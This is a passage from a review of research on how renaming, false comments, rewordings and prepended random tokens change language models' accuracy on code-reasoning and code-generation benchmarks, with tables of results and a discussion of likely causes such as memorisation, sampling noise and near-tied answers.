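All of these models gave nearly the same share of correct answers when renaming, rewritten conditions and dead code were combined, but they used 1.6 to 2.4 times as many tokens. A benchmark that records only answers would count them as invariant and miss the extra tokens, so an experiment on prepended keys should also record the number of reasoning tokens.

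More reasoning does not always protect models against false hints, meaning text that names a wrong answer. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B kept their accuracy but used more than twice as many tokens as usual, while o3-mini lost more accuracy at high reasoning effort than at low effort.

In four of the 479 LiveCodeBench questions, QwQ-32B's reasoning ran past 32,000 tokens. Lam and colleagues describe a case in which the model worked out the correct answer, −1, then reached a comment that gave the answer as 12. It tried to justify 12, couldn't reconcile it with the code, rechecked its work repeatedly, and ended by writing "Hmm" more than 12,000 times. Lam and colleagues call this reasoning collapse. They saw it only with plausible false hints, so there is no reason to expect it from a ticket number.

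### The same changes on newer models

Most of the models tested in CodeCrash are now more than two years old. *TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models, about half of them newer, with the same kinds of changes. It used new questions from the programming sites GeeksforGeeks and HackerRank and masked the function names from the start, so renaming removed less information than on LiveCodeBench.

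The table gives their results for six models, as relative changes in per cent. GPT-4.1 answered directly, and the other five reasoned first.

| Model | Unaltered accuracy | Structural changes | False comments | False prints | False hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.5 | +0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.9 |
| o4-mini | 99.0 | −0.5 | −13.6 | −1.5 | −6.8 |
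| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94.7 | −8.6 | −2.5 | −7.1 | −7.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.6 | −2.5 | −27.6 | −10.8 | −8.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.8 | −12.8 | −30.5 | −27.4 | −20.7 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not get substantially worse, although Gao and colleagues write that "all models exhibit substantial performance degradation". Judging by the percentages, the test had 208 questions. If so, GPT-5's score never changed by more than one question, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's never fell by more than four. Repeated sampling could easily produce changes this small.

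The difference between useless and false additions is clearest for o4-mini and Qwen3-235B. The three structural changes together reduced o4-mini's correct answers by about one, and false comments reduced them by about 28. For Qwen3-235B, the reductions were about 5 and 56. Claude Sonnet 4, by contrast, lost more correct answers to structural changes than to false comments.

On average, the seven models that reasoned first lost 2.6% of their accuracy to structural changes and 7.4% to false comments. The nine that answered directly lost 14.9% and 22.7%. Reasoning probably accounts for much of this difference, but the models that reasoned were also mostly newer and more accurate to begin with. Running one model with reasoning on and off would isolate the effect of reasoning.

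### Ordinary but unrelated names

CodeCrash replaced names with neutral placeholders such as `Var_1`. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr instead replaced the identifiers in CRUXEval with names from 50 popular Python projects. They chose the names at random, picking common ones more often. For example, the variables `s` and `k` in the rotation function could become `path` and `name`. Common names are easy for a model to process, but they can suggest a meaning that the variable doesn't have.

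All 14 models lost accuracy after this renaming, by an average of 4.3 points. GPT-5.2 alone accounts for more than a third of that average. Without it, the average loss is 2.8 points, close to the 2.4 points in CodeCrash even though the models and the new names were different. For eight of the 14 models, McNemar's test found no significant difference between the original and renamed versions.

Gemini 3 Pro fell from 99.2% to 98.4%, a loss of about seven questions. GPT-5 Nano, a small, cheap model, fell from 97.2% to 93.9%.

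The study also tested code rewrites that swapped the two sides of an expression, reordered blocks, exchanged `for` and `while` loops, or inserted dead code. These lowered the newer models' scores more, by 3.4 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 9.3 points for GPT-5 Nano.

*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026), a later comparison of models and people reading obfuscated code, suggests that the meaning of the new names matters. It compared standard renaming with an adversarial version whose names were much further in meaning from the originals. Disruption around the renamed identifiers made high-confidence errors more common. The disruption lowered accuracy when the new names were moderately or very far in meaning from the originals, but raised it when they were close.

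### GPT-5.2's fall from 99% to 76%

GPT-5.2 did far worse than the other models in the renaming test, falling from 99.2% to 75.8%. The other results from Spiess and colleagues cast doubt on whether this drop measures sensitivity to names.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 Nano | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.2 | 97.2 | 99.2 |
| Identifiers | 75.8 | 93.9 | 98.4 |
| Code | 76.4 | 87.9 | 95.8 |
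| Inputs | 79.6 | 96.6 | 99.4 |
| Instruction | 76.2 | 97.1 | 99.4 |
| Instruction and inputs | 76.0 | 96.9 | 99.3 |

The last three rows cover the 684 functions for which Spiess and colleagues could generate ten new inputs. GPT-5.2 scored 99.1% on those functions with nothing changed.

The new instruction told the model to analyse the type and value of every variable strictly, and to give the type and message of any exception (a runtime error). It also came with a different worked example. Spiess and colleagues wrote it because GPT-5.2 had correctly predicted only 15% of exceptions under the standard CRUXEval prompt. With the new instruction, GPT-5.2 predicted 81% correctly. None of the questions in the table involves an exception, so their correct answers stayed the same. GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better on the original questions with the new instruction, while GPT-5.2's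 score fell by 23 points.

Spiess and colleagues found that, in about 4% of the cases GPT-5.2 had previously got right, it now predicted an exception that didn't occur. They couldn't explain its other new errors, and they leave the cause of its fall in accuracy open. They suggest that GPT-5 Nano may be steadier because it is a compressed version of GPT-5 and compression can reduce overfitting, but this is a guess about how OpenAI built it.

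GPT-5.2 may have memorised CRUXEval, which has been public since 2024. Memorised answers would be useless for new inputs and might be hard to retrieve when the code looked different. Accuracy would then fall to the share of answers the model could work out for itself, perhaps 76%.

The result for the changed instruction is hard to reconcile with this. A model that had memorised a function's output for a certain input should still do better on that question when only the instruction changes. But with the new instruction, GPT-5.2 did no better on the original inputs (76.2%) than on new ones (76.0%). If it had memorised the outputs, its recall would have to depend on the exact wording of the whole CRUXEval prompt. That seems unlikely, because in OpenAI's own test the model reproduced a SWE-bench fix from a task number and a fragment of the bug description.

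A difference in run settings fits the scores better. GPT-5.2 might have reasoned at length in the original run and answered more or less directly in all the others. A score of 99% is typical of a model that reasons before it answers. In CodeCrash, for example, o3-mini got about 98% on CRUXEval. A score of 76% is only a little above the 71% that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got in the same paper when they answered directly.

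A single unusual run could have produced all of these drops, because the 99% in each comparison probably comes from the same set of replies. Reasoning can make this much difference. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, on programs that are mostly harder than CRUXEval's. On the inputs that took fewer steps to run, the model scored 93.0% with high reasoning effort and 46.2% with minimal reasoning.

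It would also explain why GPT-5 Nano beat a much larger model, if Nano was reasoning in every run. But Spiess and colleagues report only that they used the default settings for all three models. They don't give the reasoning level or the number of reasoning tokens, and nothing in the paper shows that the settings changed between runs.

Brittleness, the remaining possible explanation, doesn't fit GPT-5.2's scores well. Some changes should harm a brittle model more than others, as they did GPT-5 Nano, which lost 9 points when the code was rewritten and almost nothing on new inputs. GPT-5.2 scored between 76% and 80% whatever changed. New inputs are also just other questions about the same functions, so a model that could work out 99% of the original answers should be able to work out nearly as many of the new ones, as the other two models did.

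GPT-5.2's mistakes on new inputs were also concentrated in certain functions. It passed the strict robustness test, which requires a correct answer on every input, for 56% of the functions. If its errors had been spread randomly across functions, that figure would have been about 10%. This suggests that the errors arose more because some functions were consistently too hard for the model than because it was sensitive to small changes.

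The most likely cause of GPT-5.2's 23-point drop seems to be a difference in run settings, followed by memorisation. In either case, the average loss of 2.8 points for the other 13 models is a better guide to how much GPT-5.2 depends on variable names, because its own drop doesn't measure that.

Researchers could settle the matter fairly cheaply by fixing and recording the reasoning effort, then testing GPT-5.2 on the original functions and on newly written ones of the same kind, with and without renaming. If the model had memorised the benchmark, it would do unusually well only on the original functions in their original form. If the settings were responsible, renaming would make little difference at any fixed level of effort. If the model were brittle, renaming would lower its accuracy on the new functions too.

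### One hundred ways to word the prompt

*Re-Evaluating Code LLM Benchmarks Under Semantic Mutation* (Pan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence on instructions, from an older model. It tested CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on a CRUXEval task with 100 versions of the prompt. The worst version's pass@5, the chance that at least one of five answers is correct, was 5.4% below the original prompt's, and the best version's was 11% above it.

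To create the versions, Pan and colleagues divided the original prompt into its instructions, section tags, tag formats and separators. GPT-4o then made small changes to these parts, one at a time, such as replacing the tag `ANSWER` with `solution`, using `===` instead of a line break, or paraphrasing the instructions. The researchers checked by hand that the meaning stayed the same.

As with strings picked out by a search, these two extremes out of 100 overstate the effect of a typical rewording, and part of the spread is sampling noise. Unlike a prepended key, some of the changes also affect the tags the model must write around its answer, so part of the difference could come from reply format rather than reasoning.

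Pan and colleagues tested ten open models on eight coding tasks. More capable models were not clearly more stable, and the prompts that worked best for one model were rarely the best for another. The effects of pseudo-words also differed from model to model.

### Testing models from late 2026

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of CodeCrash, or of the renaming test, on models released in the second half of 2026. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* comes closest, but it made no cosmetic changes. It tested models on 371 Python and C++ programs, most from hard contest problems, and varied the input so that the same code ran for a shorter or longer time.

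GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy at high effort fell from 93.0% on the shorter runs to 77.0% on the longer ones. Across the four models tested at high effort, the longer input changed 339 answers about the Python programs from right to wrong and only 26 from wrong to right. Each question got one reply, so some of these changes may be noise, but noise alone would not produce such an uneven split.

If prepended keys affect strong reasoning models at all, the effect should be easier to detect on these longer runs than on CRUXEval. The pseudo-words tended to have the most effect on questions where the model was unsure. Gemini 3 Pro gets about 99% of CRUXEval right, so it probably has few such questions left there, while a model that scores 77% on the longer runs is likely to have many more.

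## Renaming and rewording in other programming tasks

Names and wording matter more in other programming tasks than in output prediction, where the program and its input determine the answer. It is reasonable for a programmer to use a function's name to work out its purpose, and a programmer writing a function may have only a short description to work from. A drop in accuracy after renaming or rewording is therefore harder to interpret in these tasks, because the change may have removed information the model needed.

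### Four tasks with the names changed

In Face/Off, Shen and colleagues tested renaming on four tasks. In the matching task, a model decides whether a short description fits a function. In the search task, it ranks functions by how well they fit a description. The other two tasks are summarising a function in one sentence and completing a half-written function. The first three tasks use 600 functions from CodeSearchNet, a collection of documented open-source code. The completion task uses HumanEval exercises without their descriptions, so the model has to infer the goal from the names and the first few lines of code.

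Each function appears with its original names and in three renamed versions. One uses names of similar meaning, another uses placeholders such as `func0` and `var0`, and the third uses names from an unrelated function, so the rotation function might become `count_vowels(text, limit)`. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the four chat models.

| Model and task | Original names | Similar names | Placeholders | Unrelated names |
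|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, matching | 94.0 | 91.8 | 87.6 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, matching | 90.5 | 86.6 | 85.3 | 73.1 |
| GPT-4o mini, matching | 88.3 | 84.7 | 79.7 | 67.9 |
| Llama 3 70B, completion | 62.2 | 52.3 | 58.3 | 40.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, completion | 86.2 | 83.1 | 89.4 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o mini, completion | 88.2 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 73.2 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the fourth model, also did worst with unrelated names. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so they are old for a study published in September 2026.

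Half of the descriptions in the matching task are wrong, so guessing would score 50%. The models still rejected most of the wrong descriptions after renaming, but also rejected more of the right ones. GPT-4o mini accepted 76.5% of the right descriptions with the original names, 59.5% with placeholders and 39.2% with unrelated names.

These losses are much larger than the 2.4-point drop that neutral names cause on CRUXEval. Some of the difference is expected, because a description of a function's purpose often overlaps with its name.

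More surprisingly, all four models did better at completion with placeholders than with names of similar meaning, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 even did better than with the original names. Judging by the percentages, this last gain is only about four exercises out of 127. Shen and colleagues suggest that a similar name can bring in slightly wrong associations, whereas `var0` brings in none, but they didn't test this.

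In the search task, three specialised models compared numerical representations of the functions and the descriptions. Their scores fell from 91–94 to 37–47 with unrelated names, on a scale where 100 means the right function always comes first.

One control in Face/Off is closer to a prepended key than any of the renaming is. Shen and colleagues inserted a block of dead code into each function and left the names alone. In the matching task, this lowered the accuracy of each of the three models in the table by less than one point. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest model, was the only one clearly hurt, and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 64.0%.

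### Missing names and false names

A lower score could mean that a model lacked the information in the old names or that the new names misled it. To distinguish between these explanations, Shen and colleagues gave each model a function with unrelated names taken from another function, then had it choose between descriptions of the two functions.

| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Unrelated names |
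|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92.8 | 81.4 | 52.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6 | 98.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0 | 98.6 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.0 | 99.0 | 76.1 |

Three of the models could choose correctly without help from the names, so the missing names can't explain their errors in the last column. The false names must have led them to choose the wrong description. This matches the output-prediction results, in which false comments usually did more harm than useless code.

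The summaries shifted in the same direction. When the code had unrelated names, its summaries were more similar to the description of the function the names came from than to a random description, though they were still most similar to the correct description.

Shen and colleagues also give an example from the completion task, a half-written function called `mean_absolute_deviation`. The existing code computes the average of a list of numbers, and the missing code has to return their average distance from it. GPT-3.5 Turbo completed the function correctly with the original names and with placeholders. When the function was called `even_odd_count`, the model instead wrote code that counted the even and odd numbers and returned the difference. This is a single case, chosen because the answer changed, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

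The function's own name seems to matter most. When Shen and colleagues replaced one name at a time, the summaries scored lowest after they changed the function's name (16.8 on a measure of word overlap, against 18.5 for a parameter and 19.0 for a local variable), even though a function's name appears only about once in its code and a parameter's about three times. CodeCrash found larger losses on LiveCodeBench than on CRUXEval, which fits this pattern because only LiveCodeBench had informative function names to begin with.

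Shen and colleagues added solved examples with altered names to some prompts. In others, they explained that the names might be wrong and asked the model to replace them with placeholders before answering. Both methods improved several summary scores when the code had unrelated names, but no model recovered its original score. Retraining smaller models on code with placeholders also narrowed the gap, but made their summaries of ordinary code slightly worse.

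### Summaries of whole classes

*When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of code. ClassEval consists of Python classes (bundles of related functions and data) with long, descriptive names, while LiveCodeBench's contest solutions often use one-letter variable names. GPT-4o graded each summary of the code against a reference, on a scale up to 100.

| Model | ClassEval, original | ClassEval, renamed | LiveCodeBench, original | LiveCodeBench, renamed |
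|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 58.7 | 73.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 | 72.1 | 87.7 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 66.4 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

One of the ClassEval programs implements Minesweeper. With the original names, GPT-4o recognised the game and described how a player wins. With the names obscured, it described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned a game. The second summary is worse, but GPT-4o didn't necessarily misread the code. The word "Minesweeper" was in the original names, and a programmer who had never seen the game could hardly have recovered it from the rest of the code.

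Contest solutions usually implement a recognisable procedure, such as turning a string into a palindrome, so a model can work out their purpose from the code. The small changes on LiveCodeBench suggest that the large losses on ClassEval came mostly from missing information.

### Names when the code contains the answer

Le and colleagues also tested output prediction, where missing information can't explain a change in accuracy. They used only programs with many branches and loops (37 classes and 96 contest solutions), renamed them in four ways, and ran each question five times. Averaged over the same four models, accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points.

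| New names | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral placeholders | −3.7 | −7.0 |
| Strings of look-alike characters | −9.3 | −14.1 |
| Terms from another field, such as medicine | −1.8 | −9.4 |
| Names that suggest the wrong behaviour | −4.0 | −3.2 |

The paper's text describes the LiveCodeBench losses as double-digit for nearly all models, but only six of the 16 are that large. The ClassEval figures are rough because each class counts for 2.7 points.

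Misleading names did much less harm here than look-alike ones. On ClassEval, DeepSeek V3 lost 20.7 points with look-alike names but only 1.2 with misleading ones. In Face/Off, by contrast, names from unrelated functions did the most harm. The tasks probably explain the difference. To summarise or match a function, a model has to work out what the function is for, and a false name can mislead it. A model tracing a program has to keep the variables apart, which is harder when their names look alike, whatever the names mean.

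A prepended key should cause neither problem, because it doesn't suggest a purpose for the function and the model never has to track it through the program.

Some of the losses may also be due to memorization. Le and colleagues gave the models new inputs whose correct outputs differed from the published ones, then counted how often each model still gave the published output. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did so 13 times with the original names, 5 times with look-alike names and 2 times with misleading ones. The corresponding counts for Llama 4 Maverick were 9, 5 and 3, and DeepSeek V3 never gave a published output on this benchmark. The original names apparently helped two of the models recall published answers, which would also have raised their scores on the original inputs.

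Le and colleagues released the renamed classes as a benchmark called ClassEval-Obf. Obscured names should make it harder for models to recall memorized code, but testing whether renaming affects their performance also requires the original programs.

Renaming made no significant difference in the Face/Off control on variable types, where the code also contained the answer. GPT-4o mini even scored higher with a misleading name (84.9%) than with a placeholder (79.5%). Shen and colleagues conclude that names matter less when a model can find the answer without them.

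That conclusion is plausible, but the control is weaker than it looks because it changed only one variable in each program, while the main experiments changed every name that could safely change. A smaller change would probably have a smaller effect anyway. Renaming everything in the same 317 cases would be a fairer comparison.

### What a function name adds to a description

When a model writes code, it can infer from the function's name which problem to solve. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) took 50 LeetCode problems, deleted more of each description at each of ten steps, and checked whether code from GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still passed the original tests.

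They report that median pass rates stayed above 85% after they deleted 90% of the text, as long as the function kept its name. When they replaced the name with `solved`, the median fell to 65%. The 90% figure is doubtful because they describe deleting 10% of the remaining tokens at each step, and ten such steps would leave about 35% of the text. With either amount deleted, the models still often wrote the right program from very incomplete instructions.

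The models are unlikely to have done this by reasoning alone. LeetCode's problems are public, and a familiar name may be enough for a model to recall the whole task. The name also wasn't superficial in this experiment, because it was a large part of what remained once most of the description was gone. A model that does worse without it has lost information about the task.

A second test shows the opposite fault, excessive invariance. Ismailov and Asanova used Claude Sonnet 4 to change the task by replacing single words, for example "max" with "min". A correct reply to the new task should usually fail the original tests, but 46% of replies passed them when the function kept its original name, and 34% when it was renamed `solved`. So the models often solved the familiar problem instead of the one in the prompt, and the original name made this more likely.

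These figures are approximate. Some altered problems may have had the same answers on the original tests, so a model that passed those tests may still have noticed the change. Nobody wrote tests for the altered problems, so failing the original tests doesn't show that a model solved the new problem.

In a third test, Ismailov and Asanova replaced ordinary words with obscure technical ones, such as "characters" with "phonemes" in a problem about counting the words in a string. All six models they tested, including three with built-in reasoning, still split the text at the spaces. They treat this as a failure to adapt, but it is arguably a sensible reading, because a string of text contains no phonemes and the word therefore looks like a mistake.

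Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, test the effect of function names more cleanly because they kept a full description. They first reworded the descriptions in HumanEval but kept the function names, then changed the names too. Rewording lowered the share of exercises solved by an average of 3.9 percentage points across ten models, and renaming lowered it by another 3.2 points.

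The effects varied a lot between models. With the reworded description, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 96.3% under the original name and 89.0% after renaming, a loss of about 12 exercises. GPT-5 mini lost 5.4 points from the rewording but only 1.9 from the renaming. HumanEval is old enough that many models have probably seen it, so some of these losses may again come from weaker recall.

### Which rewordings were superficial

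Akli and colleagues changed descriptions in three ways, and the results varied by benchmark. The table shows the average change across the ten models, in percentage points.

| Change to the description | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One requirement removed | −11.8 | −0.9 |
| Vaguer words and names | −7.1 | −0.2 |
| Typing and formatting errors | −1.1 | −0.4 |

Only the last row is a superficial change in the strict sense. Removing a requirement can change the correct program. In one exercise, "between every two consecutive elements" disappeared from an instruction to insert a number into a list, so the model had to guess the rule from an example. Vaguer words can also lose information, as when "sort" becomes "arrange". Typing errors are closer to a prepended key, and they did little harm. (The paper's text puts their effect on HumanEval at 1.5 points, but the scores of the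 ten models average 1.1.)

Akli and colleagues attribute the small losses on LiveCodeBench to repetition in its problems, which include constraints, input formats and worked examples separate from the description. A model can often use these to recover what the description no longer makes clear. HumanEval problems usually have only a short description.

The small average changes also conceal changes in both directions on many individual problems. On the 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems, models given vaguer wording failed an average of 43 they had solved before and solved 41 they had failed. Akli and colleagues conclude that the original wording sometimes misleads models. In one example, removing an upper limit on road lengths led a model to the correct method for finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

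Akli and colleagues' main evidence that some prompts contain misleading words is that 69 problems went from failed to solved in at least two models when the wording was vaguer. But if each model's gains had fallen on random problems, about 58 problems would have improved in at least two models, given the 411 gains across all ten. When a requirement was removed instead, 27 problems improved in at least two models, compared with about 31 expected by chance. These counts therefore don't show that the prompts contain misleading words, though some may well do.

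Roh, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Code Collapse*, report far larger effects, ranging from a 42.1-point drop to a 35.3-point rise. They had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, rewrite 100 LeetCode problems, for example as stories or games. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then rated from 1 to 10 how well each kind of rewrite preserved the original logic.

Stories scored 8.9, but the "distracting constraints" that produced the 42.1-point fall scored only 3.8. These constraints were meant to be irrelevant, yet one of the paper's examples states that the input is a palindrome, which could lead a careful programmer to write a different program. The largest rise came from changing the worked examples, which scored 6.7, so neither that rise nor the 42.1-point fall came from a purely superficial change.

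The figures are also unreliable. The 35.3-point rise took Llama 3.1 8B from 19% to 54.3%, but the paper's breakdown by difficulty implies a final score of 31%, a rise of 12 points. The largest fall in the main results is 54.3 points, not 42.1. Both falls were in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores. That model lost at least 26 points under every kind of rewrite, while no other model lost more than 13 under any. The cause may be specific to that model or to how the experimenters ran it.

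Outlining a program before writing it did not reliably protect models from changes to the task description. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility*, asked two models of about 7 billion parameters to write programs either directly or after a pseudocode outline. They altered the descriptions in seven ways, including random capitals, swapped letters, synonyms, and translation into another language and back.

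| Change to the description | Direct answers | Pseudocode first |
|---|---|---|
| Random capitals | 9.7% | 12.7% |
| Swapped letters | 15.8% | 16.7% |
| Replaced letters | 14.5% | 19.7% |
| Added synonyms | 12.5% | 8.0% |
| Changed word endings | 10.1% | 22.1% |
| Translation and back | 10.3% | 6.4% |

The figures are average relative changes in the share of problems solved, with gains and losses both counted as positive. They therefore include sampling noise, and the models solved so few problems that a small difference in the number solved is a large relative change. For example, DeepSeek-Coder solved 22 of the 298 problems (7.4%) in one benchmark when it answered directly, so solving two more or two fewer would be a change of 9%.

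The results are too noisy to rank the individual changes, but they do not show the clear benefit that chain of thought brought in output prediction, possibly because a program trace contains the computation, while pseudocode only sketches a program the model still has to write. If the model has misread the description, the pseudocode will contain the same mistake. The robustness test covered only these two models, so larger ones might still benefit.

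### Agents that can search and run code

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running tests. Unlike a model that gives a single answer, it can notice and correct a mistake. In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?*, Drăgoi (2026) tested whether this ability makes agents less sensitive to superficial changes.

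The thesis used 25 tasks from two open-source Java projects. Drăgoi renamed about 900 classes, methods and variables per task, then also rewrote loops and conditions, and finally reordered the methods as well. Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5) and Codex (with GPT-5.1-Codex) attempted each version ten times. The table shows the change in the average score (the percentage of tests passed).

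| Version of the project | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed | +2.6 | −0.3 |
| Renamed, with rewritten loops and conditions | +1.6 | +1.3 |
| All of these, with reordered methods | +2.1 | +0.1 |

None of these changes was statistically significant. Scores varied more between repeated runs on the same version, with an average standard deviation of 3.6 points for Claude Code and 10.6 for Codex. Most of this variation came from runs that scored zero because the code didn't compile. Without those runs, the averages stayed within 0.3 points of the originals.

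Drăgoi also checked whether the scores were close enough to count as equal. For renaming and the other changes, Claude Code's average stayed within 2.5 points of the original on 19 of 25 tasks, and Codex's did on 13 of 24. The remaining tasks were too noisy to judge. A separate rank-based test found that Claude Code did significantly better with all the changes than with none, which is further evidence against a general drop in scores.

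The changes may have made the agents search more. With all of them in place, Claude Code read 15.7% more lines and Codex 14.3% more. Only Claude Code's increase was significant, and only barely, on the 13 tasks with complete records. Reasoning models in CodeCrash similarly kept their accuracy but used more tokens. But an agent's effort also varies greatly between runs of the same task. On one task with all the changes, ten runs with the same score used between 1.7 and 19.1 million tokens.

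For comparison, Drăgoi cites work by de Koning and colleagues on models that repair programs without an agent's tools. After similar changes, the success rates of seven models fell by 4.1% to 16.0%. The agents may have done better because they could run tests, but they also used newer models. Running the newer models on the same tasks with and without tools would show how much the tools contributed.

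The renaming was also mild. GPT-5 mini chose plausible new names and updated the task descriptions to match, so the agents could still infer roughly what the code did from the names. Drăgoi renamed only files near the original fix, which left some familiar code for the agents to recognise. The results are good evidence that ordinary refactoring won't noticeably harm these agents' performance, but they don't cover misleading names.

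The thesis also covers only two agents and two Java projects, and Drăgoi warns that the results may not carry over to other agents, languages or projects.

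## Explanations of the accuracy changes and ways to reduce them

Four explanations could account for the accuracy changes in these experiments, and each implies something different about a random key. More than one can be true, since renaming a program may affect a model differently than placing a key above it.

| Explanation | Expected effect of a random key | Where changes should appear |
|---|---|---|
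| Added tokens tip near-tied answers | Gains and losses on single questions, little change on average | Questions where the model is unsure |
| Models use names and comments as shortcuts | Little or none | Programs with changed names or false comments |
| Models recall benchmark questions | Little, unless the key disturbs recall | Published questions but not new ones |
| Sampling noise and misread replies | None on the reasoning itself | Repeated runs of one prompt, and replies in an unusual format |

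### How a key can tip a near-tie

A transformer processes each token by drawing on the tokens before it, a step called attention. It gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The design doesn't force the weight on a key to be zero, so a key above the code takes some of the attention that would otherwise go to the code.

Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, describe the result for long runs of a repeated token, such as a slash:

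new output = λ × old output + b

Here λ is the share of attention left for the original tokens, and b is what the added tokens contribute. Every slash contributes nearly the same thing, so b points in one direction. The tokens in a hexadecimal key differ, so b presumably varies from key to key. In their tests, adding slashes raised six models' scores on a set of mathematics problems by 0.3 to 2.6 percentage points. Altering the first layer's activations without adding any text produced similar gains, which supports their account.

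A key also moves every later token to a higher position, which matters in models that represent absolute positions. Many recent models instead represent the distances between tokens, and a key above the program does not change the distances between the program's tokens.

Such small disturbances matter most when two answers are almost equally likely. Suppose a model has narrowed the result of the rotation function to `"cdeab"` and `"deabc"`, and the log-odds of the correct answer, ln(p / (1 − p)), are 0.1. The correct answer's probability, p, is then 1 / (1 + e<sup>−0.1</sup>), or 52.5%. If a key shifts the log-odds by 0.2 towards the wrong answer, they become −0.1 and p falls to 47.5%.

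With sampling, the model's accuracy on this question falls by five percentage points. If the model always picks the more probable answer, it goes from always right to always wrong. On a question with log-odds of 4, the same shift would only lower p from 98.2% to 97.8%. On other questions the key might shift the log-odds towards the correct answer, so average accuracy could stay about the same.

The pseudo-word experiments fit this pattern fairly well. Answers changed in both directions, a model's uncertainty predicted the size of a change but not its direction, and more reasoning reduced the changes. Zhang and colleagues also had three models flag questions with ambiguous or incomplete wording. The flags predicted neither the size nor the direction of the changes, so the changes seem to depend on the model's own uncertainty rather than on defects in the question.

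The example oversimplifies by applying the same shift to every question. In the experiments, the changes were larger for uncertain questions even in log-odds, so the shifts themselves seem to be larger for those questions. A short key may also affect quite different questions from a long document. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens of pseudo-words had a correlation of 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000.

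### Copying from the key

A key might also make its own tokens more likely to appear in the answer. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, call this contextual entrainment. They placed a single random word, such as "Promotion", before a factual question, such as what colour mangoes are inside. In all five models they tested, the random word became more probable as the answer. Such context often made a word 10 to 100 times more probable, but the word usually remained unlikely because its initial probability was between 0.001% and 0.1%.

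Larger models may copy random words more. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured the effect in logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. In the Cerebras-GPT family, a random word's logit rose by 0.82 in the smallest model (111 million parameters) and by 1.97 in the largest (13 billion). False statements had less effect in larger models, raising the wrong answer's logit by 9.69 in the smallest and 2.30 in the largest. Both trends also appeared in a second model family.

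Suppose a function returns 440 and a model gives 440 odds of 20 to 1 over 441. The key in the earlier table contains the token `441`. In the largest Cerebras model, a random word gained 2.18 logits relative to the correct answer. If `441` gained as much, that would divide the odds by e<sup>2.18</sup>, or about 9, and the probability of 440 would fall from 95% to 69%.

That is probably far too high for a real prompt. Kukreja and colleagues put the random word directly before a short unfinished sentence, whereas in a real prompt an instruction and a whole program come between the key and the answer. The models are also old and small by current standards, and the trend may not continue to models many times larger.

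Copying can't be the only cause of the changes, because the pseudo-words had an effect even though they shared almost no tokens with the correct or incorrect answers. Zhang and colleagues draw the same conclusion. In the planned experiment on keys, the new wrong answers could help show whether the model copied from the key or the key tipped a near-tie between answers. Copying should produce answers that contain pieces of the key, while tipping a near-tie should produce mistakes the model already makes without a key.

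### Phrases and prefixes that steer a model

Text can also make an answer more likely without containing it. Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Challenging the Explanation Based on Preceding Tokens*, studied the words that a model writes just before its answer. In one example, a student listens to Einstein's lecture, and the model writes "he learned the theory of" and then "relativity". Replacing "he learned the theory of" with "he studied the principle of" made "relativity" less likely, even though the meaning was similar.

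In 82.4% of cases, such replacements lowered Llama 2 7B's log-odds for the original answer by more than 1. Replacing Einstein with someone called Lily still lowered the log-odds by 2.24 on average, more than ten times the 0.2 shift in the rotation example.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the model may use unrelated words to help produce its answer. A simpler explanation is that "the theory of" often comes before "relativity" in ordinary text. Huang and colleagues also kept only cases in which Llama went on to produce the expected answer, which favours phrases that lead to it. The reported percentages are consistent with a sample of 17. A random key has no such word associations, so these results don't imply that it would cause shifts of this size.

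However, a model can learn to use a meaningless prefix. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, trained small models on open-ended tasks, such as listing the connections of a network that forms a circle. In their method, called seed-conditioning, they put a random string before each training example, then gave the trained model new strings. Different strings led to different valid outputs, even when the model always picked the most probable token.

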